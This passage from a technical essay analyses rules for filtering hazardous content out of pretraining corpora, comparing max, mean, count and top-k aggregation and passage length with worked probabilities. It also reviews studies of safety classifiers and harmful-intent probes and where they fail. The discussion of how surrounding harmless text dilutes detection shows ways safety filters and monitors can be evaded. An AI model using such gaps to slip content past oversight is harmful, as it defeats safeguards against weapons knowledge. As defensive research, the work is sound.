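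Briakou and colleagues removed training examples that contained translated sentences, which made up 0.5% of their data. Without them, the score of a 1-billion-parameter model translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell less, from 24.0 to 22.2. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text identified as English still scored 17.3, which the researchers attribute partly to foreign text that their detector missed and partly to similarities between languages.

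The kind of text matters as well as the amount. When Shao and colleagues removed all the mixed-language documents they had found, about 2% of the corpus, average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with matching translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Restoring the much larger group that merely mixed languages, such as articles with foreign quotations, raised it only to 12.4. The models learned much more from a small amount of directly instructive text than from a larger amount of text with stray mentions. A passing reference to a pathogen in a history book probably resembles the stray mentions, but a complete laboratory protocol is closer to the translations.

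*Just Go Parallel* (2025) also reports that translation ability depended on how often bilingual material appeared, and that it vanished later in training once a model had used up its supply of translations. The defence is therefore reasonable for a passage whose content appears nowhere else. But a filter applies the same rule to every document. If 1,000 of a million textbooks each contained a dangerous passage, a mean rule with a threshold of 0.1 would leave in nearly all of those passages. A model might retain little if they covered 1,000 different subjects, but it would learn much more if many explained the same procedure in different words. Wei and colleagues found that models could recall personal details from reworded biographies. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model, given only a name, recalled these details better from reworded biographies than from exact copies.

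## Requiring several suspicious passages

Under the *count rule*, the filter drops a document if the classifier flags at least *k* of its passages, where the developer chooses *k*. Setting *k* to 1 gives the max rule. With a higher *k*, a single false alarm is no longer enough to make the filter drop a book. Harmless passages also can't offset a dangerous one, because they never lower the count.

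The rule can also be written in terms of the sorted scores. Let *s*₍₁₎ be a document's highest passage score, *s*₍₂₎ its second highest, and so on. At least *k* passages score above the threshold exactly when

*s*₍ₖ₎ > *t*.

A two-flag rule therefore depends only on the second-highest score. Whether the highest score is 0.51 or 0.999 makes no difference.

### The price of a second flag

If the classifier's errors are independent, the number of false flags in a harmless document follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *j* flags among *n* passages is *C*(*n*, *j*) *a*ʲ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where *a* is the passage false-positive rate and *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* passages from *n*. The filter keeps the document if there are fewer than *k* flags, so the document false-positive rate is

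1 − Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) *a*ʲ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, …, *k* − 1.

The harmless virology textbook has 120 passages and *a* is 0.005, so the book gets no flags 54.8% of the time and exactly one flag 33.0% of the time. A two-flag rule keeps the book in both cases and drops it only 12.2% of the time, compared with 45.2% under the max rule.

The textbook with one dangerous passage reaches a count of two if the classifier flags that passage and at least one of the 119 harmless ones, or if it misses the dangerous passage and flags at least two harmless ones. With a recall of 90%, the chance of a drop is 0.9 × 0.449 + 0.1 × 0.120, or about 42%.

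The table gives the chance that the filter drops each document, and adds a version of the textbook with three dangerous passages.

| Flags needed | Harmless textbook | Textbook with one dangerous passage | Textbook with three dangerous passages | Forum post with one dangerous passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2% | 94.5% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 41.6% | 98.4% | 0.45% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 11.0% | 84.0% | 0% |

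The 42% drop rate is worse than it looks because each of those drops involves at least one false alarm. A perfect classifier would flag only the dangerous passage, so the count would be one and the filter would always keep the book.

The two-flag rule does even worse on the forum post, keeping it more than 99% of the time although half of it is dangerous. A document with only one passage can never reach two flags, and much of the web consists of such documents. A developer who uses a count rule on passages therefore needs a separate rule for short texts, such as dropping them for a single flag.

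The rule does much better when the dangerous material is spread over several passages. With three dangerous passages in the textbook, requiring a second flag lowers detection by less than two percentage points and keeps about three quarters of the harmless textbooks that the max rule would drop. A full laboratory protocol could easily run to 1,500 tokens, while a single crucial paragraph would not. The filtering experiments described so far did not measure how often hazardous material in long documents comes in longer stretches, so it is hard to say which column of the table matters most in practice.

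A count rule also allows the classifier a higher false-positive rate per passage. To lose no more than 1% of harmless textbooks, a developer needs a rate of about one in 12,000 if a single flag is enough to drop a document, one in 800 if the rule requires two flags, and one in 275 if it requires three. An ordinary test set is large enough to measure the last two rates.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, and the count rule depends on that assumption more than the max rule does. Suppose again that false alarms come in runs of four neighbouring passages. The filter then drops 14% of harmless textbooks whether it requires one, two, three or four flags, because any book with one false flag has at least four.

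Differences between subjects cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.1% of passages in harmless technical books and 0.1% in all others. A two-flag rule would reduce the share of other books dropped from 11% under the max rule to 0.7%, but it would still drop 96% of the technical books, down from 99%. The developer would have to require six flags to keep more than half of the technical books. The count rule therefore keeps most books that have only stray errors, but it does little to protect a virology textbook whose subject repeatedly triggers the classifier.

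### Word lists that need two matches

The clearest examples of count rules in pretraining corpora use word lists. A match with a listed word serves as a flagged passage, and developers require two matches because many listed words also have innocent uses.

O'Brien and colleagues built their list of suspicious biology terms from 15,231 papers of the kind they wanted to remove. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms from each paper and then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if those 15,231 papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Some are narrow, such as the names of particular viral mutations, but a random sample also includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "immune complexes". O'Brien and colleagues give the cut-off for the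 number of terms as more than two in one place in the paper, but as two or more in their blog post.

They tested the list on two sets of documents:

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 98.21% | 44.02% |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that belonged to the target. The high recall applies only to scientific papers and texts derived from them. The web pages came from a sample that the list had already flagged, so every hazardous page among them counted as a correct detection and every harmless one as a false alarm. Adding 1,027 hazardous and 6,637 harmless web pages raised the published counts of correct detections and false alarms by almost exactly those numbers, which confirms this. A hazardous web page with only one listed term could not have entered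 the test, so the list's recall on the web is unknown.

The same sample gives a better idea of the list's precision on web text. Llama classified only about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web pages as hazardous, even though it was instructed to lean towards that label. The list also flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in the first test set. Two matches out of 6,178 terms is a low threshold for a biology paper, and a textbook would almost certainly meet it.

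When O'Brien and colleagues filtered with the list alone, their model's accuracy on weapons-related biology was 29.90%, slightly lower than the 30.50% they reached by adding the classifier. The count rule was therefore an effective filter on its own, but most of the additional text it removed seems to have contributed little to the knowledge they were trying to keep out of the model.

Earlier corpora used the same idea for other kinds of unwanted text. For *mOSCAR*, a collection of web pages with text and images in 163 languages, Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) removed a page as toxic if it contained at least two distinct words from a list for its language, because a word such as "breast" is often harmless. This removed between 0.47% and 2.13% of documents, depending on how much text the language had. They then read 1,000 removed documents each in English and French and found toxic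 content in 568. Their wording is unclear about whether that is 568 of 1,000 or of 2,000, so the precision was either 57% or 28%. For adult content they used the max rule instead, removing a page after one match and accepting that this would discard safe pages too.

The words must be distinct because a medical article may use "breast" fifty times, and a rule that counted occurrences would drop it over one ambiguous word. Counting different words is a simple way to avoid treating a repeated error as several pieces of evidence. A filter that scores passages has no such obvious safeguard. The developer could ignore flags on neighbouring passages, but that would also discount a dangerous protocol that runs from one passage into the next.

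In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) used a higher count for personal data in their three-trillion-token corpus. If a web page had up to five email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, they replaced each with a placeholder. If it had more, they removed the page. They masked data in 0.02% of documents and removed 0.001%. They describe the removed pages as having a higher "density" of personal data, but the rule is a fixed count that ignores length, so it removes both a one-page staff list and a 300-page report if each has six phone numbers. For Reddit posts, which are often short, they removed the whole post if it contained any personal data. Whether they masked or removed the data made no difference to the models they trained, as they expected with so little text affected.

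### Fixed counts and fixed shares

Requiring a fixed number of flags still favours short texts. If a document has *n* passages, each falsely flagged with probability *a*, and is short enough that false flags are rare, the chance of at least *k* false flags is roughly *C*(*n*, *k*) *a*ᵏ, which grows with the *k*-th power of length. Doubling the length of a short document therefore doubles its risk of being wrongly dropped under the max rule and multiplies that risk by about four or more under a two-flag rule.

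Requiring two flags increases the relative imbalance between short and long documents. Under the max rule, the filter is about 45 times as likely to drop the harmless textbook as the harmless forum post. Under the two-flag rule, it is nearly 5,000 times as likely, since the forum post has only a 0.0025% chance of getting two false flags. The absolute losses, which matter to the developer, are lower for both documents, but this benefit shrinks as documents get longer. A harmless book of 600 passages gets three false flags on average, and a two-flag rule drops it 80% of the time.

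The obvious remedy is to raise the required count with document length. A *proportional count rule* drops a document if more than a set share of its passages are flagged. Developers have long used rules of this kind to judge text quality. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports removing every document in which more than 20% of the sentences looked questionable, for instance because they were in the wrong language or full of technical characters. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports discarding documents from another multilingual collection when the ratio of listed sexual words to all words was too high, which removed about 1% of documents in each language.

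Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, filtered web text for a small German and English model and removed documents in which the ratio of profane words exceeded 0.005. They chose a ratio to spare documents with only isolated profane terms. This threshold removes a 400-word page with at least three profane words and a 40,000-word book with at least 201. A single profane word removes any text of fewer than 200 words, so for those texts the rule is the same as the max rule.

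That policy may be sensible for profanity, but it brings dilution back for dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer drops documents in which more than 2% of passages are flagged. The forum post needs only one flag to be dropped, so the filter catches the dangerous version about 90% of the time, as it would under the max rule. The textbook needs three flags, and the filter catches the version with one dangerous passage 11% of the time. A book of 600 passages needs 13, and if only one of its passages is dangerous, the filter has less than a one in 10,000 chance of dropping it.

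A proportional count, like a density measure, is a form of the mean rule. A fixed count comes closer to measuring the total amount of dangerous text, which is probably more relevant to what a model can learn. But in a long enough document, false alarms alone will reach any fixed count.

### Averaging the highest few scores

Both versions of the count rule throw away information, because a passage just above the threshold counts for as much as one the classifier is nearly certain about. The *top-k rule* uses the scores themselves. It drops a document if the average of its *k* highest passage scores exceeds the threshold:

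(*s*₍₁₎ + … + *s*₍ₖ₎) / *k* > *t*.

Averaging the *k* highest scores is the same as the max rule when *k* = 1 and the mean rule when *k* = *n*. Values in between limit dilution, because at most *k* − 1 other passages are averaged with a dangerous one, however long the document is. With the scores used earlier, 0.95 for the dangerous passage and 0.02 for the harmless ones, a top-3 average gives the altered textbook 0.33, compared with 0.028 under the plain mean. A book of 600 passages would also get 0.33 under the top-3 average.

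The next table compares three rules on invented scores, all with a threshold of 0.5.

| Three highest scores | Top-3 average | Max rule | Top-3 rule | Three-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56, 0.54, 0.52 | 0.54 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 0.95, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.53 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.64 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.33 | Drop | Keep | Keep |

The second row shows the main difference from the count rule, which is that one very high score makes up for two that would not earn a flag on their own. A developer may want this if a near-certain passage with two mildly suspicious neighbours is more worrying than three borderline ones. At equal thresholds, the top-*k* rule drops every document that the *k*-flag rule drops, and the max rule drops every document that the top-*k* rule drops.

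Because scores can't exceed 1, one passage can contribute at most 1/*k* to the average of the top *k* scores. If the highest score is 1, the other *k* − 1 must average more than (*kt* − 1)/(*k* − 1) for the filter to drop the document, where *t* is the threshold. With *k* = 3 and *t* = 0.5, they must average more than 0.25. If *t* is below 1/*k*, a single score of 1 is enough.

In practice, the top-*k* rule may behave much like a count rule, because many classifiers score most texts close to 0 or 1. Soldaini and colleagues saw this in the toxicity classifiers they ran on single sentences of web text. If every passage scores either about 0.95 or about 0.02, the top-3 average can take only four values, roughly 0.02, 0.33, 0.64 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.3 then requires one high score, 0.5 requires two, and 0.8 requires three. The harmless textbook with one false alarm gets the same score as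 the altered textbook in which the classifier flags the dangerous passage, so no threshold separates them. Averaging can improve on counting only to the extent that intermediate scores are informative.

A rule that requires *k* suspicious passages can't drop a document with fewer than *k* passages, so short documents need a separate convention. *OwlSight* (2026), which describes a monitor for the written reasoning of AI models, averages the two highest window probabilities, or uses the single probability if the text has only one window. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but logits have no such limit, so one extreme window can dominate an average of logits. For example, if one of eight windows has a logit of 20 and the other seven have logits of −2, the average logit is 0.75. This corresponds to a probability of 0.68, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would drop the document. The average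 of the eight probabilities is 0.23, so the same filter would keep it.

### A top-eight average for weapons-related conversations

The most detailed experiment with a top-*k* average used chatbot conversations, not pretraining documents. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with chemical and biological weapons while a model is still writing its answer. They used a *probe*, a tiny classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The probe gives every token a logit, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges, which averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the researchers needed a rule to connect the token logits with a single label.

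They started from SWiM (sliding window mean), a method from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models. SWiM averages the logits over each run of 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single outlying token is less likely to cause a false alarm. During training, it calculates a separate error for every window and gives much more weight to the windows with the highest logits. In use, a running average replaces the window, and one flag at any point in the answer counts as a detection, so the final decision is a max rule over smoothed scores.

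He and colleagues suspected that this training method taught the probe to react to isolated keywords. A harmless discussion among biologists contains many of the same terms as a dangerous request. The first of their two changes was to average the logits of the eight highest windows and train the probe on that average. A harmful exchange would then need several high windows, and a harmless one would need low scores even in its eight most suspicious windows.

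The second was a penalty on uneven logits. For each exchange, they calculated the variance of the window logits, weighting suspicious windows more heavily, and added a hundredth of it to the training error. A sharp spike among otherwise low logits raises this variance. They applied the penalty only to harmless examples, because a harmful exchange can contain an initial request and a later follow-up with ordinary text in between, and evening out its logits would weaken a real signal.

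They compared the result with SWiM and four other probes. One averaged all the token logits, another weighted tokens by their own logits, and a third learned the weights separately. The fourth, RMAttn, took a weighted average within each window and then the maximum over windows. Other researchers developed it for Google's Gemini models. The main measure was the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, with false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. This is roughly the average share of harmful exchanges that a probe catches over that range.

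The next table gives this measure, in percent, for probes on three open models. "Penalty" means the variance penalty on harmless examples only.

| Method | Chemical: Llama 3.1 | Chemical: Qwen3 | Chemical: Gemma 2 | Biological: Llama 3.1 | Biological: Qwen3 | Biological: Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMAttn | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 |
| RMAttn with penalty | 72.52 | 70.40 | 72.64 | 57.44 | 55.99 | 74.18 |
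| SWiM | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| SWiM with penalty | 79.30 | 74.37 | 77.29 | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Top-8 | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top-8 with penalty | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

On biological text, the top-8 average alone improved on SWiM by 12 to 17 points. On chemical text, the gain was only one to two points, and for Llama 3.1 it was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The penalty helped in every column, but usually by less than switching from SWiM to the top-8 average did. In the chemical tests, applying the penalty to both harmful and harmless examples gave worse results than applying it only to harmless ones, for all three methods and all three models. The paper's main text reports gains of up to 7.9 points for the full method on chemical text, but its detailed results support no more than 2.8.

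He and colleagues also report that their method improved the true-positive rate by 35.55% at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report on the logarithmic measure is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35 in the table. If so, the probe caught about 36 more of every 100 harmful exchanges than SWiM did.

The biological figures average two very different tests. In the first, the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations. In the second, an in-house collection, both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology. On Qwen3, the full method beat SWiM by about 7 points on the first test and, going by the averages, by about 32 on the second. The plain average of all token logits did well on the first test, slightly beating the top-8 method on two of the three models. It did badly on the second, scoring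 26.12 for Gemma 2, against 73.99 for top-8. Almost any rule works when the harmless text is about something else entirely. The harder second test is much closer to the problem of telling a virology textbook from a dangerous document.

Averaging everything also worked poorly on chemical text. Over the seven sets of harmless text, Llama 3.1 averaged about 56 with the plain mean, 67 with logit-based weights and 75 with learned weights, compared with 81.68 with the full top-8 method. On short conversations about other high-stakes matters, which averaged about 300 tokens, the top-8 method improved on SWiM by about one point or less. He and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the length of the texts and partly to looser labels.

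The gains on biological text are large, but they don't show that the probe learned to require several separate pieces of evidence. A new window starts at every token, so eight neighbouring windows of 16 tokens cover just 23 tokens, about the length of a sentence. A single token belongs to 16 consecutive windows. If its logit is 32 higher than it would otherwise be, the average of each of those windows rises by 2, and the eight highest-scoring windows can all be among them. The top-8 average can therefore be almost as sensitive to one keyword as the maximum would be. The variance penalty doesn't rule this out, though it increases the loss when such spikes occur in harmless examples.

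Part of the improvement may come from calculating one error per exchange, rather than one per window as SWiM does, and not only from the number of windows used. RMAttn does use a maximum, but it also has a more complicated probe. He and colleagues tried averaging 4, 8 and 16 windows on Llama 3.1 and found that 8 worked best. They suggest that 16 diluted the evidence with weak windows. A comparison with *k* = 1, or with windows that don't overlap, would show more directly whether agreement between different parts of the text helps.

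The experiment also tested top-8 for training a probe, not for making the final decision. When using the trained probe, He and colleagues replaced top-8 with a running average that gives each new window a weight of 0.1 and the previous average a weight of 0.9. Giving the newest window more weight made detection worse, which does support the broader idea that a sustained signal is more reliable than a brief one.

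The result is hard to transfer to a filter for pretraining data, whose passages usually have hundreds of tokens and overlap little or not at all. Eight high-scoring passages would then be eight separate stretches of text. At 500 tokens each, they would total 4,000 tokens, far more than a single dangerous protocol is likely to fill. A sensible *k* for passages of that size would be closer to two or three.

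The improved probe still raised false alarms on expert text. He and colleagues built 448 harmless prompts around biological keywords, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo. Every method, including a full language model trained as a classifier, did worse on these prompts than on the main biological tests. Most of the probes also flagged harmless questions about how to win a computer game in which the player spreads a disease. He and colleagues found that long technical conversations could still produce a steady signal that resembled malicious planning. Requiring more suspicious windows does not help much with these conversations, because the suspicious vocabulary appears in every window.

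## How passage length changes the result

The calculations so far used passages of 500 tokens, but a developer could also choose 100 or 5,000. Passage length affects the number of passages in a document, the passage false-positive rate and passage recall. Doubling the length halves the number of passages, but the effect on the false-positive rate and recall depends on the classifier, so the developer has to measure both again at each length.

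Splitting a document into shorter passages produces more scores, so under the max rule there are more chances for one wrong score to decide the result. Short passages also lose context. A list of viral mutations can look alarming without the paragraph explaining that it comes from a vaccine study, and one step of a dangerous procedure can look harmless without the other steps. Long passages keep the context, but the text around a dangerous paragraph can lower the passage's score.

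When a passage is as long as the whole document, the choice of aggregation rule does not matter, and all the dilution happens inside the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues come close to this with 8,192-token chunks, because most of their documents fit into one chunk.

### From 500 tokens to 1,000

With 1,000-token passages, the harmless virology textbook has 60 passages instead of 120. If the classifier still wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the max rule drops the book with probability 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%, down from 45%.

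This assumption is generous. A document of *T* tokens has *T*/*L* passages of *L* tokens, so it gets *T* × *a*/*L* false flags on average, where *a* is the passage false-positive rate. If *a* stays the same while *L* doubles, the classifier makes half as many false flags per token. If the classifier instead flags a long passage whenever it would have flagged either half, *a* rises to just under 1%, and the filter drops 45% of harmless textbooks, as before. Longer passages help the filter keep more harmless books only if the added text corrects some false flags or dilutes the text that caused them, and dilution can also hide real hazards.

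If recall also stays at 90%, the filter drops the textbook with one dangerous passage 92.6% of the time, down from 94.5% with 500-token passages. The gap between the drop rates of the altered and harmless books widens from 49 percentage points to 67. If recall falls to 75%, the filter drops the altered book 81% of the time and the gap is 55 points. Below a recall of about 67%, the gap is smaller than it was with 500-token passages.

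With longer passages, the two-passage forum post becomes a single passage, so the filter catches a dangerous post only as often as the classifier flags a dangerous passage, which is 75% of the time in this example. The chance of losing a harmless post falls only from 1% to 0.5%. Lengthening passages to avoid losing harmless books can therefore weaken the filter on the short documents that make up most of the web.

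### What happens to each rule when passages are halved

Suppose the dangerous section of the altered textbook is 500 tokens long and lines up with the cuts. It fills two passages of 250 tokens, one passage of 500, or half a passage of 1,000. The table shows how often the filter drops each book if the error rates stay at 0.5% and 90% and errors are independent.

| Passage length | Passages | Max rule, harmless book | Max rule, altered book | Two-flag rule, harmless book | Two-flag rule, altered book |
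|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 240 | 70.0% | 99.7% | 33.8% | 93.9% |
| 500 tokens | 120 | 45.2% | 94.5% | 12.2% | 41.6% |
| 1,000 tokens | 60 | 26.0% | 92.6% | 3.7% | 23.4% |

Under the max rule, shortening the passages from 500 tokens to 250 removes another quarter of the harmless textbooks and catches only 5 percentage points more of the altered ones.

The count rule changes more, because the dangerous section can produce only one flag with 500-token passages but two with 250-token passages. This helps if the developer wants to catch every section of this size, but it defeats the purpose of requiring two flags if the second was meant to confirm the first. A misleading page of harmless virology can also produce two flags. If every false alarm came in such a pair, the two-flag rule on 250-token passages would drop 45% of harmless textbooks, the same share as the max rule does on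 500-token passages. It helps to think of *k* flags as *k* × *L* tokens of suspicious text, and to double *k* when halving *L*.

The top-*k* rule has the same problem. With the scores used earlier, splitting the dangerous section into two passages raises the altered textbook's top-3 average from 0.33 to 0.64. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter now drops a book it previously kept.

Passage length affects the mean rule least. Halving the passages turns one high score out of 120 into two out of 240, and the average stays at about 0.028. The average changes only if the dangerous text is shorter than a passage. If a 200-token paragraph raises the score of a 500-token passage to 0.95, that score also covers 300 harmless tokens. If the paragraph then falls within one of the two halves, the high score's weight drops from 1/120 to 1/240 and the book's average drops from 0.028 to 0.024.

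### Finding harmful sentences in long inputs

Real classifiers' error rates change as passages get longer. Ghorbanpour and Fraser, whose study of insults in artificial prompts was mentioned earlier, measured both sides of the trade-off. They took sentences of about 30 tokens from three datasets and built 128 random prompts for each combination of length, share of harmful text, position and type of harm.

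When Llama 3 judged single sentences from the dataset of toxic comments, it wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If those errors were independent, a max rule over sentences would drop 97% of harmless pages with ten sentences. When the models saw many sentences together, they flagged close to the true share but often picked the wrong sentences. Precision in prompts of 600 to 1,500 tokens was sometimes higher than for single sentences, while recall was lower.

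Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, to separate dilution from a change in the amount of harmful text. Both recall and precision fell. In 1,500-token prompts that were a quarter harmful, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two datasets. Implied insults were harder to detect than open ones, even without dilution. Qwen2.5 detected 87% of openly offensive sentences when given them one at a time, but only 59% of the implied ones.

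The sentences in these prompts were unrelated. In a real textbook, the surrounding text explains what a sentence means, so the experiment probably understates the value of context.

### Chunk sizes compared in safety classifiers

The most direct test of passage length also used classifiers that screen chatbot prompts and responses. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short safe and unsafe samples in Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 classifiers that read the input whole, average recall on unsafe samples fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. When they instead filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe sample as a control, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution by the surrounding text, and a smaller part from length itself.

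They also measured attention, the weight that a language model places on each part of its input, in six of the classifiers. The unsafe sample's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five as the input grew 128-fold. A plain average over words would have reduced the weight of a fixed-length sample by a factor of 128. These classifiers dilute the unsafe sample much less than the mean rule does, but still enough to miss most of the unsafe samples.

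The classifiers were better at finding samples at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. The gap was 7 points in 256-word prompts and 31 points in 16,384-word prompts. Recall was also two to four points higher when the surrounding text was on a similar subject. A dangerous page in a virology textbook may therefore be slightly easier to detect, although suspicious surrounding text could also cause more false alarms.

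Chen, Wu and Hu then cut the inputs into non-overlapping chunks and applied the max rule. The table gives the average F1 score of six classifiers on unsafe samples, out of 100.

| Scored as | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 82.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| 64-word chunks | 81.5 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| 128-word chunks | 81.9 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 77.4 |
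| 256-word chunks | 81.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| 512-word chunks | 81.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

Chunking made a large difference on long inputs, but the size of the chunks hardly mattered. The best size moved from 128 words to 256 at the longest length, as expected if false alarms build up with the number of chunks, but the differences are too small to rely on. A 512-word chunk contains the whole of a 256-word input, so those two scores should be equal, yet they differ by one point.

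A classifier can also get a high F1 score on this test despite many false alarms, because about 58% of the inputs were unsafe. Flagging everything would score about 73. Catching 90% of unsafe inputs while wrongly flagging 60% of safe ones would score 77, roughly the level of the chunked results on the longest inputs. In a pretraining corpus, where dangerous documents are rare, a filter with those error rates would be useless because it would flag most of the corpus.

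The Wikipedia text also made the test easier. The researchers first had several of the classifiers score it in pieces of up to 2,048 characters and removed any piece that one of them flagged, which took out many of the passages that would have caused false alarms under the max rule. In a smaller test with chat logs, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia as the surrounding text, chunking raised F1 by 12 to 24 points. For these results, they chose the chunk size, or no chunking, according to the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. Such tailoring added little in the main experiments, where a single chunk size raised the average over five test sets from 61.8 to 82.2 and tailoring raised it to 83.6.

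*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) also reports that most of the safety classifiers tested missed much more harmful text when it was surrounded by ordinary text, and that scoring in chunks recovered much of the lost detection but not all.

A little evidence comes from toxicity scores on pretraining data. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored ten documents of up to 10,000 characters with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They scored each document whole, then in chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 characters, and took length-weighted averages of the chunk scores. One document scored 0.085 whole, 0.205 in the shorter chunks and 0.243 in the longer ones. At a threshold of 0.2, a filter would drop three of the ten documents if it scored them whole, four with 2,000-character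 chunks and five with 5,000-character chunks. For all five documents longer than 5,000 characters, the average chunk score was higher than the whole-document score. Ten documents are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a threshold chosen for one passage length can't be assumed to work at another.

Prabhumoye and colleagues also compared models trained on filtered data. Removing toxic samples of 2,000 tokens made a model 16% less likely to produce toxic text, while removing documents that scored as toxic when read whole made it only 4.6% less likely. Dilution may explain part of this difference. But they replaced the removed samples, and not the removed documents, with clean text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of passage length.

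Outside safety, the best passage length varies with the task. *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) found that the best length for search systems ranged from 64 to 1,024 tokens, depending on the documents and the model. *ChunkRank* (2026) tested question answering on documents of about 1,300 tokens. When an answer required facts from several places, a model scored 34.6 reading the documents in 256-token pieces and 55.1 reading them whole. On two sets of questions without this requirement, the difference was two points or less. A protocol that is dangerous because of how its steps combine is more like the questions that required facts from several places. If no single passage reveals the hazard, no aggregation rule can recover it.

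### Where the cuts fall

Cutting documents into fixed-length passages can split a dangerous paragraph. *LMEnt* (2025) notes that cutting pretraining documents this way can even split a name. If a paragraph of *d* tokens starts at a random point and the passage length *L* is at least *d*, the chance that a cut splits the paragraph is about *d*/*L*. For a 200-token paragraph, that is 80% with 250-token passages, 40% with 500-token passages and 20% with 1,000-token passages. Each fragment of a split paragraph contains less evidence than the whole, so the classifier may miss both.

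Overlapping passages solve this problem. If each passage repeats the last 200 tokens of the one before, any paragraph of up to 200 tokens appears whole in at least one passage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier for chatbot inputs, uses windows of 4,096 tokens that start every 2,048 tokens, and flags the input if any window is unsafe. The classifier runs about four times on a 10,000-token input, compared with three times without overlap. On very long inputs, an overlap of one half nearly doubles the compute needed.

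Overlapping passages also make the max rule more likely to drop a harmless document. With 500-token passages starting every 250 tokens, the textbook has 239 passages, including the original 120. The filter therefore drops at least the 45% of harmless textbooks it dropped before. If errors on the 239 passages were independent, it would drop 70%. The true figure should be in between, because passages that share half their text tend to share errors.

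The count rule can also count the same text twice. When passages overlap by half, nearly every sentence appears in two passages, so one dangerous paragraph or one misleading sentence can produce two flags. A developer can avoid this by counting only flagged passages that do not overlap one another. The top-*k* rule has the same problem, but double counting barely changes the mean because it applies to almost all of the text.

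Another option is to cut at paragraph breaks. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a system that splits training documents at headings, then splits any section longer than 2,048 tokens at paragraphs, sentences or commas. The system discards fragments shorter than 200 tokens. Cutting at these breaks keeps related sentences together, but passages then vary greatly in length. Under the max rule, a document with many short paragraphs has more chances of a false alarm than one with the same text in long paragraphs. A hazard filter that skipped short fragments would also have to remove them from the corpus, or unscored text would get through.

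*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to read a document in segments and combine the results. Overlapping consecutive segments by a quarter improved accuracy. Splitting at paragraph breaks instead of at even lengths did not improve accuracy on human rights cases and substantially reduced it on hospital discharge summaries. Part of the reason may be that this method cut off the ends of long paragraphs. Accuracy on the discharge summaries also declined with segments of more than 128 tokens, while the court cases benefited from longer ones. These models learned how to combine their segments, so the results may not carry over to fixed rules such as taking the maximum score.

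### Classifiers trained on whole documents

A classifier that does well on complete documents can do badly on fragments of them. If it was trained on whole research papers, it may have learned to rely on titles, abstracts and the overall mix of topics, which a passage from the middle of a book lacks. *AIDetx* (2024) tested a classifier that distinguishes human from machine writing on texts cut to different lengths. Its accuracy rose until the texts reached about 400 characters in one dataset and 600 in the other, or roughly 100 to 150 tokens. These lengths are not a guide for a weapons filter, because detecting hazardous knowledge may need more context than detecting writing style. However, a developer can run the same test on any classifier.

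The safest approach is to train the classifier on passages cut the same way as those it will score, and to measure both error rates on such passages. This requires labeling each passage separately, because copying a document's label to all its passages would mark 119 harmless passages of the altered textbook as dangerous.

### Reading only a sample of passages

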